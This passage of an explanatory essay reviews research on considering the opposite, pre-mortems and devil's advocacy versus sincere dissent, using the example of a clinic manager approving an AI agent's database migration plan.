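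Lower overconfidence also doesn't imply higher counterfactual sensitivity, because people can become less overconfident by lowering their confidence in everything. An approver who did this would be warier of sound and unsound plans alike. Koriat and colleagues also calculated "resolution", which measures how well people's confidence separates the questions they got right from those they got wrong. In the first experiment it rose from 0.009 to 0.018, but neither this increase nor the four-point rise in correct answers was statistically reliable. The experiment is good evidence that listing reasons makes people less overconfident, but only weak evidence that it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

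### How the question changes what comes to mind

Mussweiler and colleagues explain anchoring through selective accessibility. When people are asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they test whether it might cost exactly that by searching their memory for facts that fit, such as that a Mercedes or a BMW costs even more. Those facts are still fresh when they give their own estimate, so it ends up close to 40,000. Considering the opposite also brings other facts to mind, such as the price of a small hatchback.

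Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues propose in *Selective hypothesis testing* that a similar one-sided search lies behind many different biases. They add that this kind of search often reaches a satisfactory judgment efficiently, which may be why people keep doing it. A manager who reads the clinic's plan to see whether it is fine will recall that the clinic closes at weekends and that reception dislikes the old system, neither of which has anything to do with the interpreter notes.

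To test the technique outside the laboratory, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers) and asked what it was worth. The experimenter mentioned thinking of 2,800 marks to half of the experts and 5,000 marks to the others. The experimenter then told half of each group that a friend thought 2,800 was too low, or 5,000 too high, and asked them for arguments against the price.

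Experts who were not asked this extra question valued the car at 3,563 marks on average if they had heard the high price and 2,520 if they had heard the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among experts who were asked it, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. The reported statistics imply that the gap shrank from about 1.6 standard deviations to about 0.5. The anchor affected the experts' valuations even though they all had more than five years' experience and could inspect the car.

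The effect is large, but each of the four groups had only 15 experts, and the reduction barely reached statistical significance. The experts who gave contrary reasons had also heard that the friend disagreed with the price, so some of them may have been responding to that opinion as well as to their own reasons.

The second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues complicates the result. They showed 31 students a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%, then asked them to estimate the probability of two political events, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next German election. Before answering, some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever figure the students had seen. The gap between the estimates of students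 shown 20% and those shown 80% did not reliably shrink, though with so few students a real reduction could have gone unnoticed.

If that result is right, listing arguments shifts a judgment toward them, whether or not the judgment needed correcting. Listing arguments against a plan helps a manager who is too optimistic about it, but could also lead a manager to refuse a sound plan. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment.

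### Plausible alternatives

After people explain how an outcome could happen, they think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. A plan proposal may have a similar effect on the approver, because it explains step by step how the work will succeed. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether explaining a second outcome would undo the effect, and whether that outcome had to be the opposite of the first.

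In the first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and judged whether risk-takers make better firefighters. The evidence was evenly balanced. On a 13-point scale, students who had explained why risk-taking might help averaged 10.1, those who had explained why it might hurt averaged 5.9, and those who had explained nothing averaged 8.2. Students who had explained two different relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9. It made no difference whether the second relationship was the opposite of the first or no relationship at all.

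The third study, with 115 baseball followers, found that explaining an alternative outcome did little to lower estimates when the alternative seemed unlikely. Participants estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their division in 1993. Those who explained nothing put it at 46%, and those who explained an Expos win put it at 69%. The estimate was 45% when participants also explained a win by the St. Louis Cardinals, 51% when the second team was the Chicago Cubs, and 45% when participants picked the second team themselves. It was still 64% when the second team was the Florida Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to do well.

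An agent that must state an alternative could meet the requirement with an implausible one, like the Marlins. If the clinic's agent wrote that it had considered copying every appointment by hand, the manager would agree that this was a bad idea and might remain just as confident in the weekend move. Keeping the old copy for a month is a plausible alternative, and thinking about how it would work might lead the manager to ask what the old copy could be needed for.

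Hirt and Markman's second study, with 548 students, raises a problem for explanations based on memory alone. The students read about two football teams and explained how one of them might win. Explaining both a narrow and a convincing win by the same team removed the bias from their predictions, even though the facts they remembered still favoured that team more than the facts other students remembered. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise that the outcome is less predictable than it seemed, so they imagine other outcomes themselves. In these studies the researchers had created the bias by asking for the first explanation, and the second returned people to roughly where they would have been without either. This is some reason to expect the technique to counteract a one-sided proposal, but it doesn't show that it makes people judge better than they would unaided.

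### When more reasons backfire

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for ten reasons against a judgment worked less well than asking for two. It studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once one knows it. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most were also told who had won, half of them that it was the British and half that it was the Gurkhas. Some then had to list either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won.

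In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who had to list two thoughts gave the losing side a 45% chance of having won. Those who had to list ten gave it 24%, although they had produced nearly seven thoughts on average. In the second, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the actual result if nobody had told them the winner:

- Students who didn't know the result gave a probability of 48%.
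- Students who knew it and listed nothing gave 58%.
- Students who knew it and had to list two thoughts gave 54%.
- Students who knew it and had to list ten thoughts gave 68%.

Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. On a seven-point scale, the students who had to list ten thoughts rated its difficulty at a median of 6, and those who had to list two rated it at 3. People who struggle to think of ways that events could have gone differently infer that there were few, and become more certain of the outcome they know.

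Another possibility is that people run out of good reasons and find their own eighth or ninth unconvincing. Schwarz and colleagues cite an experiment on the 2000 American presidential election that counts against this. Before the election, participants predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by 4.7 points. After Gore conceded, they listed 12 ways he could have won, and the researchers then remarked that the task was extremely difficult and that perhaps only people who knew a lot about politics could complete it. With this other explanation for the difficulty, participants did draw on their reasons, and even overestimated their earlier prediction, recalling a lead of 7.5 points.

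The same pattern appeared in a task much closer to reviewing a plan. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Kadous, Krische and Sedor in which professional financial analysts read a company's plans and listed zero, two or 12 ways the plans might fail. Listing two made their forecasts less optimistic, but listing 12 did not.

Asking the clinic's manager for ten objections could therefore do more harm than asking for two. Even two might be hard for someone who has never moved a database, and the manager could take that difficulty as a sign that the plan is sound, when it only reflects their inexperience. The election study suggests that people discount the difficulty if they attribute it to their own lack of knowledge, but a manager may need a reminder to do so.

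### How well the effects hold up

There is little doubt that these biases exist. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large anchoring effect (Hedges' *g* = 0.825) that remained large after correction for publication bias. There is less evidence that considering the opposite corrects such biases, and that evidence is more mixed.

Considering the opposite is weakest against hindsight bias. Schwarz and colleagues quote a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and others, which concluded that attempts to reduce the bias "have generally been unsuccessful." They suspect that many of those attempts made the task too hard, but the earlier studies seldom reported enough detail to check. In their own group's work, listing three contrary reasons eliminated hindsight bias among students who had just received an exam grade, but in the second war experiment, students who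 listed two thoughts did not differ reliably from those who listed none. The harm from asking for ten thoughts was clearer than the benefit of asking for two.

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tested the technique on judges in Swedish municipal courts and found little effect. They sent the judges a short case in which a witness in an assault trial had served a sentence for weapons offences. The judges had to decide whether this made the witness less credible, and some first had to write reasons why it would and why it would not.

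Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 79% of those who wrote reasons considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76% of those who did not. Among 372 lay judges, the figures were 61% and 63%. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons reduced the weight professionals gave the conviction, which they call weak evidence, and a 38% probability for lay judges. Most judges gave the conviction no weight even without writing reasons, so there was little bias to remove. The judges also wrote reasons on both sides, and in the 1980 study the group that wrote one reason for each side did not reliably improve.

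The results for overconfidence are more encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials of training, with 10,941 participants in total. According to *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's summary of the research, overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce, and practice with feedback worked better than lessons that only explained a bias. This suggests that approvers would benefit from finding out afterwards which of their approvals were mistakes. However, the trials tested teaching, so they don't show that a one-line question on an approval screen would have the same effect.

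### Reading reasons instead of finding them

In nearly all of these experiments, people thought of the contrary reasons themselves. An approver who reads an agent's stated objection does not have to search for any. If the technique works because searching brings neglected knowledge to mind, reading an objection may help less.

Hirt and Markman describe an experiment by Koehler (1994) in which people who came up with their own hypotheses before making predictions considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who evaluated a set provided by the experimenter. The experiment was about hypotheses, so it is only indirect evidence about objections to a plan.

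Reading arguments instead of listing them avoids the backfire. In a 1996 experiment that Schwarz and colleagues describe, Wänke, Bless and Biller had some people list arguments and others only read their partners' lists. The readers were more persuaded by a long list than by a short one, but the people who had written the lists were not. Readers don't experience the difficulty of coming up with a tenth argument, so they don't take it as a sign that arguments are scarce. This suggests that an agent could list several objections without making the manager surer of the plan, provided the manager reads them. However, a long list may also put a manager off a sound plan.

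How easily a text reads can influence people's judgment of it, much as how easily reasons come to mind influences people who think of their own. Schwarz and colleagues report an experiment that asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Of the 17 people who saw the question in a clear font, 15 missed the error and answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 who saw it in a font that was hard to read. The sample is tiny and doesn't justify printing plans in a hard-to-read font. But language models write smoothly, which may make a flaw in a plan, or in the objection attached to it, easier to miss.

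Supplied material can still help. In one version of the experiments by Lord and colleagues, the materials presented the opposite possibility, and this also corrected judgments more than the request for fairness did. In the baseball study, people who explained a win by a team the researchers had named did about as well as those who chose the team themselves, as long as the team was plausible. The people given a team still had to work out how it could win.

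That suggests splitting the work between the agent and the manager approving the plan. The agent can identify which other designs were feasible, so it could name a serious alternative, such as keeping the old copy for a month, and the manager could write one reason why that might turn out better. The manager would then have to think about what the clinic might need from the old records, which include the interpreter notes.

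## Pre-mortems

When the clinic's manager considers the opposite, the weekend move might still work or fail. In a pre-mortem, the manager assumes that it failed and only has to explain why. The question might be, "It is three months after the move to the new booking system, and the move was a disaster. What happened?"

The technique comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how firefighters, nurses, military officers and other experienced people make decisions at work. In a podcast interview with the New York Fed, Klein dates it to the 1980s. Klein's company held reviews after disappointing projects to find out what had gone wrong, and Klein wondered why it waited until a project was over to do this.

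### The procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a short article for managers, sets out the method, and the later interview adds some details. A session usually takes place at a project's kickoff meeting and lasts about 20 minutes.

1. The team goes through the plan until everyone understands it and knows their own part in it.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed. Klein pretends to look into an infallible crystal ball and sees a fiasco so painful that team members avoid eye contact when they pass in the hall.
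3. Everyone spends two minutes writing down, alone, every reason for the failure, including reasons that they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
4. Team members take turns to read out one reason that nobody has given yet, starting with the project leader, and someone records them all.
5. Everyone spends another two minutes writing down what they could personally do to prevent these problems.
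6. The project manager goes through the list afterwards, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein added the fifth step after people complained that the exercise worked too well on teams that were ready to start. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on a 2003 book by Klein, recommends dealing with the two or three most worrying problems first and holding another meeting about the rest. It also advises teams to reread the list every three or four months to notice problems as they emerge.

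Klein settled on two minutes for the writing step by trial and error. After one minute people were still writing, and when they had more than two minutes, many ran out of ideas. A time limit may also avoid the backfire Sanna and colleagues found when they asked for ten thoughts, because participants have no quota to fill.

### Risk lists and requests for comments

People in a pre-mortem assume that the plan has failed and explain why, whereas someone compiling a risk list asks what might go wrong. According to the National Weather Service's handout, Klein thinks that people who worry about a plan in the usual way unknowingly limit their thinking because they still assume the plan will work. A manager listing risks for the clinic's move might write "conversion runs late" and stop there. A manager who has to explain a disaster needs to find a bigger cause, because a late conversion wouldn't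 be enough to produce one.

A pre-mortem also changes what people gain by speaking up. When a leader ends a planning meeting by asking whether anyone sees a problem, an objection disrupts the team's harmony. McDermott (2023) saw people stay silent in this situation at a class on pre-mortems that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to review the agenda and then, as part of the lesson, asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. In a pre-mortem, by contrast, people show how clever and experienced they are by finding a plausible problem that the others have missed.

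In one pre-mortem described in Klein's article, an executive at a very large company said that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. In another, for a military project, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

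The clinic's interpreter notes are the same sort of problem, because reception knows about them but nobody has asked. But an approver usually reads a plan alone, with no colleagues to impress or learn from. To hold the kind of session Klein describes, the manager would need to bring in a receptionist and spend 20 minutes on a plan that takes one minute to read.

### Where the 30% comes from

Articles about pre-mortems often cite a figure of 30%, which Klein attributes, in his article, to 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that they found that "prospective hindsight", or imagining that an event has already occurred, "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for ...".

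In *The premortem*, Collins goes back to the study and gives a more modest account. Mitchell and colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They did not assess how good the reasons were, so the result does not support the word "correctly". Someone who would normally think of ten reasons would think of three more using prospective hindsight, and all three could be far-fetched.

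The claim has changed further as others have repeated it. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by contractors at American nuclear and energy sites, describes it as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. A textbook chapter, CUNY's *Perform a Project “Premortem” to Fix Problems Before They Happen*, credits the 30% to imagining what "could go wrong", which is close to what the comparison group did. Mitchell and colleagues were more careful, writing in a line quoted by the Journal of Accountancy that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making".

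Prospective hindsight combines a future date with a settled outcome, but a question can include either one alone. "It is March. How did the move go?" gives a date but leaves the outcome open, while "This plan is certain to fail. Why?" settles the outcome without giving a date. Collins attributes the extra reasons to treating the event as certain. An approval screen that only asked the manager to picture the clinic in March would therefore probably leave out the part that matters, the settled outcome.

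### Effects on confidence

Most experiments on pre-mortems have measured how confident people are in a plan. Collins describes the first, from 2010, in which Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students evaluate a plan for locking down during an H1N1 flu epidemic. The students worked under five conditions, and those who imagined that the plan had failed lost significantly more confidence than the others, about twice as much as students who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

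Veinott and colleagues attribute the drop to the certainty of the outcome and the focus on reasons for failure. A later experiment by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, *Premortem*, helps to separate the two. It gave 53 students an email in which their university's IT department responded to a possible security breach by telling everyone to change their password within five days. Some students imagined that this plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure (*d* = 0.81, a large effect), and only they differed from the students who did the unrelated task. Both imagined outcomes were equally certain, so certainty alone doesn't make people less confident.

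In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no reliable difference in confidence between people who did the pre-mortem alone and people who did it in groups. That is mildly encouraging for an approver working alone, but a sample of 43 could easily miss a real difference. Colleagues would also be expected to help more by contributing different knowledge than by changing the approver's confidence.

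Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran much larger studies and found a side effect. Participants made a prediction or set themselves a goal. The pre-mortem group then imagined that it had turned out badly and listed at least two reasons. Other groups imagined a good outcome, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were given no exercise. No study included all four groups.

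| What participants predicted or aimed for | Participants |
|---|---|
| Results of the basketball playoffs | 937 |
| Results in fantasy football, a game based on real players' performances | 708 |
| Reaching a personal health goal | 615 |
| Number of anagrams solved (pilot study) | 85 |

The pre-mortem reduced confidence, most clearly compared with imagining a good outcome. But people who did it also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than other participants to take an opportunity to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction. Gandhi and colleagues do not report whether the pre-mortem made predictions more accurate or goals easier to reach.

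A manager who blames the clinic's disaster on a power cut completes the exercise without learning anything about the plan. The manager may be less likely to do this than Gandhi's participants, because an agent wrote the plan and the manager has less reason to protect it. Klein's procedure might also help, since a group would hear several explanations and, in the fifth step, consider what each person could do, but nobody in these studies worked in a team.

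### Why lower confidence is not better judgment

Suppose an approver accepts only plans that they believe have at least a 70% chance of success. Plan A has a 90% chance and plan B has a 40% chance, but the approver rates both at 90% and would approve both. A pre-mortem then lowers their confidence in each plan by 25 points, to 65%, so they refuse both.

The true chances average 65%, so the approver was overconfident by an average of 25 points before the pre-mortem and is no longer overconfident. If an experiment measured only overconfidence, the pre-mortem would look like a complete success. Yet the approver still can't tell the plans apart. They have gone from approving both to refusing both, so their counterfactual sensitivity is still zero.

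The last row of this table shows a pre-mortem that does help. The final column assumes that a success gains 3 units and a failure loses 7. A 70% threshold makes sense for these stakes because at 70% the expected gain (0.7 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.3 × 7).

| | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Approved | Average overconfidence | Counterfactual sensitivity | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
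| No pre-mortem | 90% | 90% | Both | 25 points | 0 points | −1 |
| Equal drop | 65% | 65% | Neither | 0 points | 0 points | 0 |
| Unequal drop | 80% | 50% | A only | 0 points | 100 points | +2 |

Plan A is worth 2 units on average and plan B loses 3. Refusing both is slightly better than approving both, so general caution helps somewhat here, but it also rejects the good plan. If plan B had been only a little below the threshold, the equal drop in both would have left the approver worse off than before.

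Average confidence falls by 25 points in both of the lower rows, so the average alone can't show which kind of drop a pre-mortem produces. Veinott and colleagues and Keysor and colleagues each had everyone evaluate a single plan, so their results show that a pre-mortem makes people warier of a plan, but not whether it would make them warier of a bad plan than of a good one.

A pre-mortem might lower the manager's confidence equally in sound and flawed plans. Hirt and Markman found that baseball followers who explained how a team might win its division thought a win much more likely afterwards. In a pre-mortem, people explain a failure, which should make failure seem more likely even if the plan is sound. Anyone can invent a story in which a sound plan fails. The manager's confidence would fall by different amounts only if the stories led the manager to check something that differs between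 plans. For example, "Patients arrived and there was no interpreter" could lead the manager to ask which field in the new system holds the notes, and a sound plan would specify the field.

The recovery in confidence needs the same scrutiny. People who have just thought of solutions feel better about a plan, but the plan improves only if someone adds the solutions to it. The clinic's manager might approve the plan thinking that staff could always go back to the old copy, even though the plan deletes that copy at noon on Monday.

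### Better risks, better plans and better results

A few studies have looked beyond confidence. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, compared pre-mortems with brainstorming. According to Collins, the participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a torpedo upgrade plan and recommend changes. The existing torpedo exploded on contact, and the upgrade would add a fuse that set it off near its target. The scenario came from a real project in which some serious risks had surprised the original team.

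A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and the changes for creativity and usefulness, without knowing which technique each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, recommended better changes, and found more of the risks that the original project had missed. This is better evidence than a count of reasons, because experts judged the quality and could compare the lists with what had happened. However, 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, and the experiment ended with recommendations, so it doesn't show whether a manager would have accepted them or whether they would have worked.

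EFCOG's report covers 39 real pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. They took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of the 425 risks that went on to projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems, and later reviews found the other 112, which the pre-mortems had missed. The two groups had similar proportions of serious and minor risks. The report concludes that pre-mortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but it had no comparison group. The pre-mortems came first, when the obvious risks had yet to be recorded, and any technique used at that point might have supplied most of the register.

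Only one of these experiments measured how well people carried out their plans. *Premortem light* (2016) reports a test in which 48 army cadets (52 in a later account) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem before three challenges and its usual plan check before the other three. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall.

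The cadets' results are the best evidence that pre-mortems can improve what people do as well as how they feel about it. But the cadets carried out their own plans soon after making them, while the possible failures were fresh in their minds, so they could avoid a mistake even if the plan hadn't changed. An approver hands the plan back to an agent, so the pre-mortem can help the agent only through what the approver writes down.

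Two further experiments at the same university compared the pre-mortem with imagining the worst case. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons and solutions, but the numbers did not reliably differ. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. People who approve AI plans are more often judging a complex, unfamiliar plan than their own group's, but this result is again only a count of reasons, and the participants first saw the plan during the experiment.

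### When the exercise becomes a formality

Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members who held pre-mortems early in a year-long video game project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, yet few teams scaled back their designs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the teams would have changed even less without the exercise. But a team can evidently list many sensible risks and still keep most of its original plan.

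Klein thinks that some firms misuse the technique. In 2019 he wrote a paper about its misuse on Wall Street, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, both former investors and professors of finance. Capital Allocators (2019), an investment podcast that interviewed all three, describes the paper as a detailed look at how to run a pre-mortem properly.

Several rules in Klein's procedure make it harder to treat the pre-mortem as a formality. The leader must state the failure as a fact, because asking "What could go wrong?" turns the session back into an ordinary request for comments. The leader also speaks first and needs to offer a serious criticism. Klein thinks people would be foolish to believe a boss who tells them not to be afraid to speak up, but that they will follow the example of a boss who has just criticized a project of their own. The written lists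 ensure that quiet members contribute, and reviewing the list every few months gives the team a chance to notice problems it never acted on.

Koller and Lovallo disagree with Klein about who should run a pre-mortem. They say it should be neither the chief executive nor the project's champion. This matters if an AI system is to imagine the failure of its own plan, because the system is the nearest thing the plan has to a champion. Koller and Lovallo also describe the pre-mortem as something people do after deciding to go ahead with a project, to reduce its risks rather than to change the decision.

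If they are right, a pre-mortem is more useful when the person approving a plan can request changes. The clinic's manager can send the plan back with comments, and "keep the old copy for a month" is the kind of change a pre-mortem should produce. A manager who can only approve or refuse has much less use for a list of suggested fixes.

Writing the results down also has a drawback. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security strategy, warn that news of a pre-mortem could leak and undermine support for a policy, and that participants could use the exercise to water down a plan or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They have therefore run theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An approval system would normally record everything. A manager who knows an auditor may later read "I thought the records might be lost" next to an approval has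 a reason to write something blander.

Klein told the New York Fed, "I've never seen a premortem fail," but was talking about how readily people join in. He has seen lasting benefits only at companies where he worked with people every day, and has not followed up other organisations. An office that adopts pre-mortems for AI plans could track the results itself by recording which plans changed because of them and what happened to those plans. If hardly any plans change, either the plans were already good or people are not seriously looking for problems. Running pre-mortems on plans with deliberately planted flaws would help to show which.

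## Assigned and sincere dissent in human groups

In a pre-mortem, everyone looks for ways a plan could fail, while devil's advocacy gives that job to one person. Before approving the weekend move, the clinic's manager could ask the bookkeeper to spend ten minutes arguing against it, even if the bookkeeper thinks the plan is fine.

### Criticism and counter-plans

In dialectical inquiry, a technique related to devil's advocacy, critics also propose a different solution, according to a Macmillan textbook. The management researcher Richard Cosier considers this the fundamental difference between the two techniques and suggests that criticism alone may bring the same benefits.

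As a devil's advocate, the bookkeeper would point out that counting records can't reveal a dropped field. In a dialectical inquiry, the bookkeeper would make the best possible case for a full counter-plan, such as running both systems for two weeks.

Sincere dissent can take either form. A receptionist who believes the clinic should run both systems, and says so without being told to, is also arguing for a counter-plan.

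### Comparisons with no critic

How effective devil's advocacy appears depends on what researchers compare it with. One common comparison is the "expert approach", which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as managers basing their strategy on analyses and proposals from staff experts. An approver who reads an agent's plan is in much the same position, since a well-informed source recommends one course of action and nobody argues the other side. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

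Other experiments compared assigned dissent with consensus, in which group members discuss a problem until they agree and nobody is assigned to object. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. To find out why, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using either technique did significantly better than their members' average, but consensus groups did not. An assigned critic apparently helped groups use what their members already knew.

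*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies from the previous fifty years. The case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy. Fjermestad notes that managers led the groups in the field but not in the laboratory, which may explain some of the difference. It is also hard to tell from a single company's experience what would have happened without the technique.

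A critic also takes up time. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. Devil's advocacy groups whose members scored low on cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see a problem from several angles, also produced worse recommendations than the other groups. That last result is tentative because the study had so few groups.

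Overall, groups with an assigned critic did better in these studies than groups without one. But a business case rarely has one right answer, so "better" usually means that somebody rated the group's recommendations more highly. The techniques also give a discussion more structure, and Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that this structure might explain the benefit, rather than the disagreement.

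### The same arguments with and without a role

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, compared assigned critics with sincere ones in two experiments. Nemeth describes the experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth had tested the case beforehand and knew people would favour a low sum. Every participant chose less than $150,000.

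The messages participants saw from the other three people were scripted. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. In some groups the third, "person B", agreed as well, and in others B argued for a high sum. Some participants thought this was B's real opinion, and others thought the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position, which Nemeth calls "cognitive bolstering". According to the published summary, quoted in the blog post *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, sincere dissent was also better at changing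 people's attitudes.

The difference in supporting thoughts that Nemeth describes in this experiment is between people who faced a devil's advocate and people who faced a sincere dissenter. It doesn't show that a devil's advocate leaves people more entrenched than they would have been if nobody had objected, although critics of devil's advocacy often cite the experiment as proof that the technique backfires.

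Participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether knowing would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same dissenting comments in every group. Participants' understanding of the accomplice varied:

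- The accomplice held the dissenting view, and nobody had asked for it.
- The accomplice held the dissenting view, and the experimenter had asked for it.
- The accomplice agreed with the majority, but the experimenter had asked for the opposite case.
- The experimenter had asked for the dissenting case, and the accomplice's own view was unknown.

Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. They came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissent was unprompted. What the devil's advocate believed made no difference, even when the advocate was known to hold the dissenting view.

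Nemeth's results don't contradict the earlier research, since a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. The two sets of studies also measured different things. More ideas would help a manager who can send a plan back with changes, but they don't show that the manager would be better at refusing an unsound plan. Changed attitudes don't show this either, since a personal injury award has no correct amount and participants who moved towards B's figure were not necessarily judging the case better.

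The gap could be wider outside the laboratory, because Nemeth's scripts made the assigned critic argue exactly as well as the sincere one. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, argues that real devil's advocates have little to gain by pressing hard and often let the consensus view prevail. The bookkeeper, for example, can stop after making two objections to the weekend move, because that is what the manager asked for.

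### Groups that already disagree

An organisation can also get dissent by choosing people who already disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested this in *Productive conflict in group decision making* with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They formed groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option beforehand or were split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

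The experiment measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. A manager with this bias would ask the agent for evidence that the conversion works, but not for a list of fields without a match. Real disagreement prevented the bias better than devil's advocacy did. The groups' confidence appeared to explain an important part of the effect, perhaps because people who are less sure of a choice are more willing to look at evidence against it.

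Assigned and sincere dissent may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups whose members had disagreed beforehand and which also used a devil's advocate. Less escalation is not always wiser, since a losing project sometimes recovers, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the behaviour was rational.

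Neither experiment established whether dissent led to the right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues designed theirs to test this. They had 135 groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student received only part of this information, in which C had three good points and three bad ones, and the others had four good and two bad. Psychologists call this a "hidden profile", because members can identify the best option only by combining what they know.

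The students stated their preferences, and the researchers used these to form the groups.

| Group before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same inferior candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

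Disagreement helped even when every member initially preferred a wrong option. Groups whose members disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. In one group that agreed, the members stated their preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts. It made little difference to the final choice whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

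When no member was right, the benefit of disagreement was only just statistically reliable. A 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus had found no benefit, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this was because few of its groups disagreed as intended. The larger gain, from having one member who was right, may partly reflect ability. The researchers couldn't assign that preference at random, and students who picked C from such unpromising information may have been unusually good at the task.

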